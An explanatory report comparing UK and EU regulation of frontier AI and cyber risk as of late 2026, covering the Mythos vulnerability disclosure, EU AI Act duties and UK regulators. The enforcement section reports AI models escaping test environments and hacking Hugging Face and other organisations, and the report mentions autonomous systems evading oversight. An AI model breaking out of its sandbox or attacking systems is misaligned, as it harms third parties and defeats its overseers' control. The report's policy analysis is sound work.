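# How the UK regulates frontier AI and AI-driven cyber risk, compared with the EU AI Act and with regulators abroad

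## Frontier AI, cyber risk and the UK bodies that deal with them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write, translate, answer questions and produce working code. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind sell access to their models over the internet. A model that is good at writing code is also good at finding mistakes in it, including those that let an intruder into the computer systems of a bank or hospital. This became an urgent concern for governments in 2026. The European Union regulates the most capable models by statute, through its AI Act. The United Kingdom has no such law and relies on voluntary testing by a government research body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), on the regulators of individual sectors, and on cyber security law.

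### Frontier and open-weight models

"Frontier" describes a model's position relative to other models, so the models it covers keep changing. In May 2025, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's technical authority on cyber security, defined frontier systems in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* as those that match or exceed "the capabilities present in today's most advanced systems". A model can therefore leave the frontier when better ones appear, even though it has not changed and is no less dangerous.

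A model's parameters, or weights, are a very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that store what the model has learned. Most leading developers keep the weights on computers they control. Customers send requests and receive answers, and the developer can refuse a request, watch for abuse or close an account. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Its developer cannot recall it after release, and a skilled user can remove its safeguards.

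A restriction on access to a closed model therefore helps only until open-weight models catch up. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In May 2026 Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, warned that cheap open-weight models could reproduce many of the discoveries of the best closed model of the day, and that defenders could no longer assume a lag of many months, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. Reproducing a known discovery is easier than making it, so the Australian warning does not mean that open models are as capable as closed ones. But both agencies' evidence suggests that restricting access delays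 the spread of these abilities by months at most.

### How an attack proceeds

Some cyber attacks, such as those that use a stolen password, need no technical flaw. The kind that AI has changed most begins with a vulnerability, which is a weakness in a system that an attacker could use to get in. Code that takes advantage of a vulnerability is called an exploit. The NCSC calls a vulnerability a zero-day if attackers find it before the software's maker has a fix. Once the maker issues a fix, or patch, the vulnerability counts as "known", but it stays open on every machine whose owner has not yet installed the update. Attackers who get in may steal data, or they may use ransomware to lock the victim's files and demand payment.

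Software makers are therefore racing to find their own flaws before attackers do, and system owners are racing to install each patch before attackers exploit the flaw it has made public. The NCSC judged that by May 2025 the time between disclosure and exploitation had shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. Owners cannot always patch that quickly. A hospital or bank has to test an update first because a faulty one can bring down its services, and some old equipment no longer receives updates.

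Defenders can also use frontier AI. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (October 2026) reports that two pilots of frontier AI helped the government find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities across its own systems. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, describes how defenders can use AI to harden systems and detect threats. But the NCSC's 2025 assessment gave only a remote chance of universal access to AI for cyber defence by 2027, and predicted a divide between the systems that keep pace and a large number that do not.

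### The Mythos disclosure of April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, a developer based in San Francisco, announced a model that it did not plan to release to the public. Over a few weeks its staff had used the model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find thousands of severe and previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found nearly all of them, and developed many of the exploits, without human steering. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another had been in FFmpeg, widely used video software, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

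Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use this access to find and fix weaknesses before attackers had similar abilities. The company expected such abilities to spread soon, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely".

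Financial authorities reacted first. On the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting in a television interview, Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported. The following week, concern over Mythos dominated discussions among finance ministers and central bankers at the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in Washington. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called it "a very serious challenge for all of us", according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial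 officials warn* (2026).

Banks use much the same operating systems, browsers and suppliers' products as one another and everyone else, so a flaw in shared software can expose many of them at once. That is why the IMF warned that frontier models could turn cyber risk into a "macro-financial shock". *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026), by the law firm CMS, quotes that warning and describes a second concern, unequal access to Mythos. Most of the organisations that could use the model were American, and the White House had asked Anthropic not to distribute it more widely. Regulators elsewhere worried that their own banks would be less well protected. Bailey, who also chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, asked Anthropic to brief the board's members, and the company agreed. On 15 May the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury issued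 a joint warning to firms.

Access has widened considerably since April. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, including a later Mythos model. Anthropic still decides who qualifies, so British defenders depend on a foreign company's judgement.

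By 22 May Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand severe flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026) reported that progress on security now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws, rather than on how fast they could find them. That month Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told British organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of urgent updates across all their software. Computer Weekly reported that he expected a "forced correction" of technical debt, the accumulated problems left by years of shortcuts in building and maintaining technology.

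In the year to 31 August 2026, the NCSC's incident team received 1,831 reports of attacks and helped in 337 incidents, 80 of which it rated nationally significant, according to O'Sullivan (2026), in *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*. These figures, from the centre's annual review published on 3 November 2026, include attacks that did not involve AI. The NCSC also forecasts in the review that a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure, using AI-powered malware, is "highly likely" by 2028, which in British government intelligence assessments means a probability of roughly 80 to 90 per cent. The NCSC expects attackers to use AI mainly to speed up and enlarge familiar kinds of attack, and its chief executive, Richard Horne, blamed the coming rise in incidents on weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for decades while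 "doing tech on the cheap", as The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) reported.

By the end of November ministers thought the rise had begun. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that there had been more AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, and that there was evidence AI had been used in an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A count of AI-assisted attacks is less reliable than the NCSC's count of incidents, because investigators often cannot tell from the traces of an attack what tools the attackers used.

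### The UK bodies and their powers

Burnham took office on 20 July 2026, amid press reports that he would abolish the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department. Downing Street confirmed the abolition, according to Times Higher Education's *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed* (2026). The government's fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes*, sets out where DSIT's work went. AISI, AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. Telecoms and online safety went to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, and science went to a renamed business department. A new AI Taskforce close to the prime minister drives overall strategy. Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy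 redesign’* reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attends cabinet and works across the business department and the Cabinet Office.

The move brought AISI closer to the prime minister but gave it no new legal powers. The table shows the status of the main bodies on 6 December 2026.

| Body | What it is | Legal powers that bear on AI or cyber risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | Research body in the Cabinet Office | None over developers; it tests models by agreement |
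| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Part of the intelligence agency GCHQ | No power to make rules or impose fines; it advises organisations and helps them in serious incidents |
| Bank of England | Central bank | Supervises major payment systems and clearing houses; its Financial Policy Committee can direct or advise the two financial regulators below on risks to the whole system |
| Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) | Part of the Bank of England | Makes binding rules for banks, insurers and the largest investment firms; can fine them or restrict their business |
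| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Regulator of conduct in financial services | Makes binding rules for most financial firms; can fine them or withdraw their permission to trade |
| Treasury | Finance ministry | Can designate a supplier to financial firms as a "critical third party", which brings it under direct oversight by the Bank, PRA and FCA |
| Information Commissioner | Data protection regulator | Enforces the duty to keep personal data secure, with fines of up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; also oversees the cyber security of cloud services, search engines and online marketplaces |
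| Ofcom | Communications regulator | Enforces security duties on telecoms companies and safety duties on online platforms |
| Ofgem | Energy regulator for Great Britain | Enforces cyber security duties on electricity and gas companies, jointly with the energy department |

None of these bodies can require a developer to submit a frontier model for testing before release. AISI has more than a hundred technical staff who study how frontier models behave, but it has no power to compel anyone. The PRA and Ofgem can fine companies, but they were not set up to study AI models. According to an interview with GCHQ in BCS's *Securing the age of AI*, AISI leads the government's AI safety testing, and the NCSC works with it on questions about a model's cyber abilities or the strength of its safeguards. For most businesses, the NCSC's recommendations are advisory. In an open letter to business leaders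 about AI-driven attacks, the government recommended the precautions it already recommended against ordinary attacks, such as Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme for basic security, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*.

### Regulating the model, its use or its target

A government that wants to reduce the harm from AI-driven attacks can place legal duties on the developer of the model, the people who use it, or the organisations that attackers might target.

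Rules on the model require its developer to test it, build in safeguards, protect the weights from theft or report serious incidents. They let a regulator act before harm occurs, and it has few firms to watch because only a handful train frontier models. However, most of those firms are outside Britain, and a safeguard on one developer's model doesn't stop criminals from misusing a rival model they have already downloaded. Narayan conceded in October, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), that openly distributed models make it impossible for a country to be "an isolated island".

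Rules on use govern what people do with a model rather than the model itself. Breaking into a computer has been a crime in Britain since the Computer Misuse Act 1990, whatever tool the intruder uses, and the government has more recently banned the use of AI to create intimate images of people without their consent. A bank that uses a model to decide on loans must still follow the FCA's rules on treating customers fairly. Such rules work well on people and firms that British courts can reach, but they do little to restrain ransomware gangs abroad or the intelligence services of hostile states.

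Rules on the potential targets of cyberattacks require organisations such as power companies, hospitals and banks to fix known weaknesses, report incidents and restore services quickly. The rules need no cooperation from the attacker or the AI developer, and they apply equally whether the attacker used Mythos, an open-weight model or no AI at all. However, the potential victims bear the cost, and stronger cyber defences do not address dangers from AI other than cyberattacks.

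British law is strongest on how AI is used and how the targets of cyber attacks are protected, while the EU also regulates the models themselves. This division is becoming less clear. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that it would explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a proposed law on the defences of essential services and their suppliers, to deal with "loss of control", meaning autonomous AI systems that evade human oversight. The government was therefore considering using a law about targets to address a danger that originates in the model.

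## What the EU AI Act requires of the most capable models

The EU AI Act has placed legal duties on the developers of AI models since August 2025. A company that offers one of the most capable models in the EU must test it for dangers such as the ability to help with cyber attacks, reduce those dangers, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine companies that fail to do this. The Act does not require a developer to get permission before releasing a model, and the developer makes the first judgement of how dangerous the model is.

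### Rules for uses and rules for models

The Act grades uses of AI by the harm they could do. It bans a few, such as manipulating people in harmful ways or scoring them unfairly. Companies that build AI for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applicants or assessing loans, will have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot and to label deepfakes, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Act places no special duties on most other uses, such as spam filters.

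A separate set of rules covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and are built into other companies' products. These rules apply to the model's developer, whatever its customers do with the model. If a bank builds a loan-assessment tool on an OpenAI model, the bank will have to follow the high-risk rules for the tool, and OpenAI has to follow the rules for the model. Developers of the most capable models have extra duties because of what the Act calls "systemic risk", which is separate from the high-risk category for uses.

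In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission had proposed it after consultations in 2025 revealed problems in implementing the Act. The amendment postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It did not delay the rules for general-purpose models.

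| Rules | Original start | Start after the Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on harmful practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties of developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| The same duties for models already on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and lending | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
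| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission's online edition of the Act marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, and it shows no changes to *Article 51*, which defines the most capable models, or *Article 53*, which sets out the basic duties of every developer. The Omnibus made the Act stricter in one respect, by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) had reported it would.

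### How the Act identifies the most capable models

A model falls into the strictest category, a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Like the NCSC's definition of frontier AI, this standard rises as models improve, and applying it to a new model requires testing. The Act therefore also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a number the developer can calculate in advance. A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers.

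Researchers usually estimate the amount of computation, or compute, with a rule of thumb:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. For each token in the training data, the computers perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need:

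6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 operations

That is just under the threshold. The Act counts training compute cumulatively, so if the developer trained the model on another 5 trillion tokens, the total would reach 1.2 × 10^25 and the presumption would apply. The Commission uses a figure one hundred times lower, 10^23, as a rough sign that a model generating language, images or video is general-purpose at all.

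A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that, according to the Act's recitals, developers should know this before training ends because large training runs take so much planning. The developer may argue that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, according to its *General FAQ*. A company that adapts someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute.

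Critics object that compute is a crude measure of danger, and the arithmetic supports them. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count in the estimate. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token and is trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, even though it is ten times the size of the model in the first example. Developers can also make a model more capable with the same compute by using better data or training it on a stronger model's answers. The success of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for training strong models cheaply, led Pinsent Masons to reconsider how relevant the measure is.

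The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as part of the category, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, include the number of parameters and the size and quality of the training data. The European Commission also lists test results, the number of users and the model's access to tools. The Commission must also change the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary.

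These powers let the Commission apply the rules later to a dangerous model that the threshold misses. But someone must first notice what the model can do, and by then thousands of people may have downloaded it if its weights are open. The threshold can also cover too many models, since one that crosses it may be well behind the frontier a year or two later. The argument for keeping the threshold is that no better measure is available before training finishes.

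### What developers have to do

Article 53 applies to every developer of a general-purpose model. The developer must write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It also needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and must publish a summary of its training data. Article 54 requires developers based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Developers of free, open-source models need neither the documentation nor the representative unless their model carries systemic risk.

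For models with systemic risk, the EU AI Act's *Article 55* adds four duties:

- to evaluate the model by up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour
- to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use
- to record serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and to national authorities where appropriate
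- to protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on from cyber attacks.

The cyber security duty requires providers to protect the model's weights from theft and its data centres from sabotage. It does not cover the security of hospitals and banks that criminals might attack with the model's help, which falls under other EU laws, such as the NIS2 directive, the Cyber Resilience Act and DORA.

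Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough, what level of risk is acceptable or how many days make a delay "undue". The EU left those details to a code of practice.

### The Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, and the AI Office published it in July 2025. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all general-purpose models. The third chapter, on safety and security, is only for models with systemic risk and sets out ten commitments (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Signing is voluntary. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, although following the Code is not conclusive proof. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties and must find another way to convince the Commission that it meets them.

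Every signatory must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale harmful manipulation of people; and "cyber offence". Cyber offence means enabling large, sophisticated cyber attacks, either by letting less skilled people carry them out or by making them more damaging. The examples given include automatically discovering vulnerabilities and writing exploits, the abilities that caused alarm when Anthropic disclosed Mythos nine months later.

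A developer starts by writing a framework that explains how it will manage these risks. For cyber offence, it must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its models have not yet reached. One tier might be exploiting known flaws, and a higher one finding zero-days without human help. The developer must also estimate when its models will reach the next tier and describe the safeguards it would then need.

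Next the developer tests the model to find out which tier it has reached. Its testers should have tools and techniques at least as good as those of the attackers they are considering, and access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues suggest allowing at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Outside evaluators who don't depend financially on the developer must also test the model. The developer can skip this outside testing if the model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any.

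The developer then estimates the likelihood and severity of harm and decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin in case the tests have underestimated the model's capabilities. It may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. One suggested safeguard is to limit access to vetted users at first, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

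The Code is more specific about protecting the model from theft. At a minimum, developers must plan for disloyal insiders and for a criminal group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. This minimum does not include the intelligence service of a large state, but developers must also plan for any other attackers they expect. They must encrypt stored weights, limit who can access them, and run models in isolated environments so that the models cannot copy themselves out. The security commitment ends once anyone can download a more capable model, presumably because a thief would then gain little from stealing the weaker one.

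By the time it releases the model, the developer must give the AI Office a report that justifies its decision and includes all relevant test results. If the office believes the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 working days for the full report, so it may not see all the evidence until after the model's release.

Critics complain that developers assess themselves. Developers set the tiers, choose the outside evaluators and decide how much risk is acceptable, and they lose money if they conclude that a model is too dangerous to sell. Two companies could look at the same test results and reach opposite decisions without either breaking the Code. However, each report must contain at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can check the developer's interpretation of the results.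 The AI Office can also ask for more samples or evaluate the model itself. How much this restrains developers depends on how closely officials read the reports and whether they are willing to challenge a company's judgement after release.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay", and the Code sets the deadline in days. The deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model contributed to the harm is enough to require a report.

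| What the model directly or indirectly led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cyber security breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

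The law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* that the Code does not settle the criteria for reporting a serious incident, which gives developers some leeway. A developer that runs its own model can search its logs for signs of an attack, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot see what people do with their copies. If a gang uses a downloaded model to shut down a power station, the two-day reporting period might therefore never begin.

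### Who has signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta has refused to sign. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (ITPro, *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*).

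Kaplan is right that the Act itself contains no tiers, no five-day deadline and no rule about random samples. But Article 55 still applies to Meta despite its refusal, so the company has to show by other means that its testing and security are adequate. The Commission will probably draw heavily on the Code when deciding what is adequate.

### The AI Office's powers

For the first year the AI Office could only ask developers to cooperate. Since 2 August 2026, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains, it has been able to:

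- request information and documents
- obtain access to a model in order to evaluate it
- require a developer to correct a failing or reduce a risk
- in serious cases, request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model
- fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The percentage sets the maximum fine for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Act describes several of these measures as requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses them or gives misleading answers. The AI Office can also commission independent experts to evaluate a model, with access to its source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The office says it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if these do not resolve its concerns.

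Critics doubt that the AI Office has enough staff. Soares reported in July that it had 145, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Together, those two teams are smaller than the technical staff of Britain's AI Security Institute. Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people, but a Commission official told Soares that the posts were only proposed and depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent scientists, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers inside AI companies. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign group that wants early and active enforcement, argued that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That would make the shortage more manageable, but smaller developers and companies that modify open-weight models would get less attention.

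There is political pressure in the other direction. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, US President Donald Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". Most of the companies that the AI Office would have to investigate are American.

### Enforcement so far

In the first use of its powers, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia by 26 August, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The requests covered cyber security, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*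 (Nemko Digital, 2026).

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 are a harder test of the rules. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Days later Anthropic said that its models had hacked three other organisations during tests. The Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 14 October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating the incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had sent the companies formal requests after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

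Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced a fine, a recall or a formal investigation under the rules for general-purpose models.

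Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the two incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. On one reading, a developer therefore has no duties under Article 55 for an unreleased model that breaks out of a test. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that come from a model's development, and that requirement would have little effect if the duties began only at release. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

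Both companies have signed the Code, which covers development before release and calls for isolated test environments. That strengthens the Commission's case that they should have foreseen the danger. But the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act's scope, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act. If the court took the narrow view, the EU's rules would not apply to a model during the months of internal testing before release, when both break-ins happened.

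## How the UK governs the same models without a dedicated law

No UK statute places duties on the developers of frontier models as such. A developer can train a model far above the EU's compute threshold and sell it in Britain without notifying the government, testing the model for dangerous abilities or writing a safety report. Most AI is "regulated at the point of use by our existing regulators", as Lord Wood of Anfield said in a written answer for the Foreign Office on 28 September (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

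### What regulation at the point of use means

AI in Britain falls under laws on data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). Most of these laws are older than the current models. If a hospital uses AI to read scans, for example, the medicines and medical devices regulator treats the software as a medical device, and the Information Commissioner enforces the rules on patients' data. The hospital and the software's manufacturer are responsible for meeting these rules, but the company that trained the underlying model usually is not.

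Like any other company, a frontier developer must protect the personal data of its British users and obey competition law, but these duties do not grow as its models become more capable. Parliament has made one narrow exception. A new offence covers AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026). The offence depends on what someone has adapted the model to do, so it does not apply to a general-purpose model that is good at hacking.

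The case for this approach is that the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, and a regulator that already knows hospitals or banks is well placed to tell the difference. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights was unconvinced. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called the existing law "patchy and confused" and found that no single body coordinates the regulators. It also found that large developers have too much freedom to pass legal liability to their customers, who often have fewer resources and are less able to spot a fault in the model. The committee wants a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator.

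The approach is also weak against cyber attacks, because a ransomware gang abroad may use a developer's model directly, with no hospital, bank or other regulated organisation in between for the law to hold responsible.

### From five principles to a promised law

The approach dates from March 2023, when Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper, a formal statement of policy, on regulating AI. It asked existing regulators to apply five principles within their own sectors:

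- safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably and withstand attack
- appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to learn when an organisation is using AI and how it reaches its results
- fairness: systems should not discriminate unlawfully or undermine people's rights
- accountability and governance: an identifiable person or organisation should answer for each system
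- contestability and redress: people should be able to challenge a harmful decision.

The principles had no legal force. The government expected to require regulators to take them into account when Parliament had time, but it never did. More than three years later, a peer in a House of Lords debate was still asking ministers to put principles for AI into law (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

Frontier models did not fit the scheme well, because a model that can write a legal contract, a chemistry lesson or a computer virus does not belong to any single sector. The Sunak government dealt with them separately, by persuasion. Before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, it encouraged developers to publish their safety policies, and set out possible safety practices in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). It also founded the institute that became AISI. By February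 2024 it accepted that the most capable models would eventually need binding rules, but thought it was too early to write them.

Labour went further in its manifesto for the July 2024 election, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It made a similar commitment in that month's King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for legislation. The government had introduced no legislation to fulfil the promise by October 2026, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026).

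### How the promised law lapsed

Keir Starmer's government prepared a bill that would have legally required companies to give their models to AISI for testing, rather than relying on agreements with them, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*. In early 2025 ministers put the bill off until the summer. They had already delayed it more than once, because they feared a backlash from Donald Trump's new administration and wanted to align Britain's policy with America's.

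The government had not introduced an AI bill by July 2025, when an MP asked whether it planned to give AISI statutory powers. A technology minister, Feryal Clark (2025), replied in *AI Security Institute* that most AI should be regulated at the point of use, and did not mention any such plan. In December the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, all but confirmed that there would be no AI bill, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025). Ministers intended to deal with particular harms through the Online Safety Act and other laws.

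They obtained one significant power this way. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to AI services, including foreign ones, through regulations that Parliament must approve. Ofcom could then demand information from the companies and fine them. But the power covers only illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI for what the Online Safety Act calls "priority offences". When Parliament passed that Act in 2023, the list of priority offences included terrorism, child sexual abuse and fraud, but not computer hacking. The power could therefore help against AI-written scams, but it would be poorly suited to dealing with a model that finds zero-days. Ministers had not used the power by mid-October 2026. They must report their progress to Parliament by 31 December unless they have laid draft regulations by then.

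The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 came five weeks after Anthropic disclosed what Mythos could do. *The King's Speech 2026*, from the Prime Minister's Office, lists 37 bills and draft bills, none of them on AI. The Regulating for Growth Bill was to give a statutory basis to AI "sandboxes", supervised trials in which a regulator relaxes particular rules so that a company can test a new product. The government had already consulted on one, the AI Growth Lab, for fields such as healthcare, planning and transport, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Science, Technology and Innovation closes consultation on AI Growth Lab*. Sandboxes loosen rules for companies that use AI but add no duties for those that train frontier models.

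Starmer left office in July without introducing a law on compulsory testing. Models improved quickly during the delay. In September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave Parliament AISI's estimate of the pace: since late 2024, the hacking tasks that the best models can dependably finish had become twice as long every five months (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). At that rate, the length grew about eightfold between the bill's postponement in early 2025 and the King's Speech of May 2026.

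The Burnham government has been less definite. A spokesperson told Business Quarter in September that the existing framework might not always be enough. Later that month Narayan wrote to the business committee that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", and in October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". But on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to submit models for independent testing, arguing that Britain could lose access to the models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*).

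### The two systems compared

The table compares what the EU requires of a developer whose model carries systemic risk with what happens in Britain, as of 6 December 2026. The EU column combines the AI Act with the voluntary Code of Practice.

| Function | EU | UK | Basis in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The Act requires it; the Code names four risks, including cyber offence | Developers write and apply their own safety policies | Voluntary practice |
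| Outside testing | The Code requires independent evaluators, with exceptions; the AI Office can also demand access to a model | AISI tests models whose developers agree | Voluntary practice |
| Incident reporting | The Act requires it; the Code allows between 2 and 15 days for the first report | Developers decide whether to report; some victims of an attack must do so | Voluntary practice for developers, law for victims |
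| Model security | The Act requires developers to protect the model and its infrastructure | Developers decide how to protect the weights; the law requires security for personal data | Voluntary practice |
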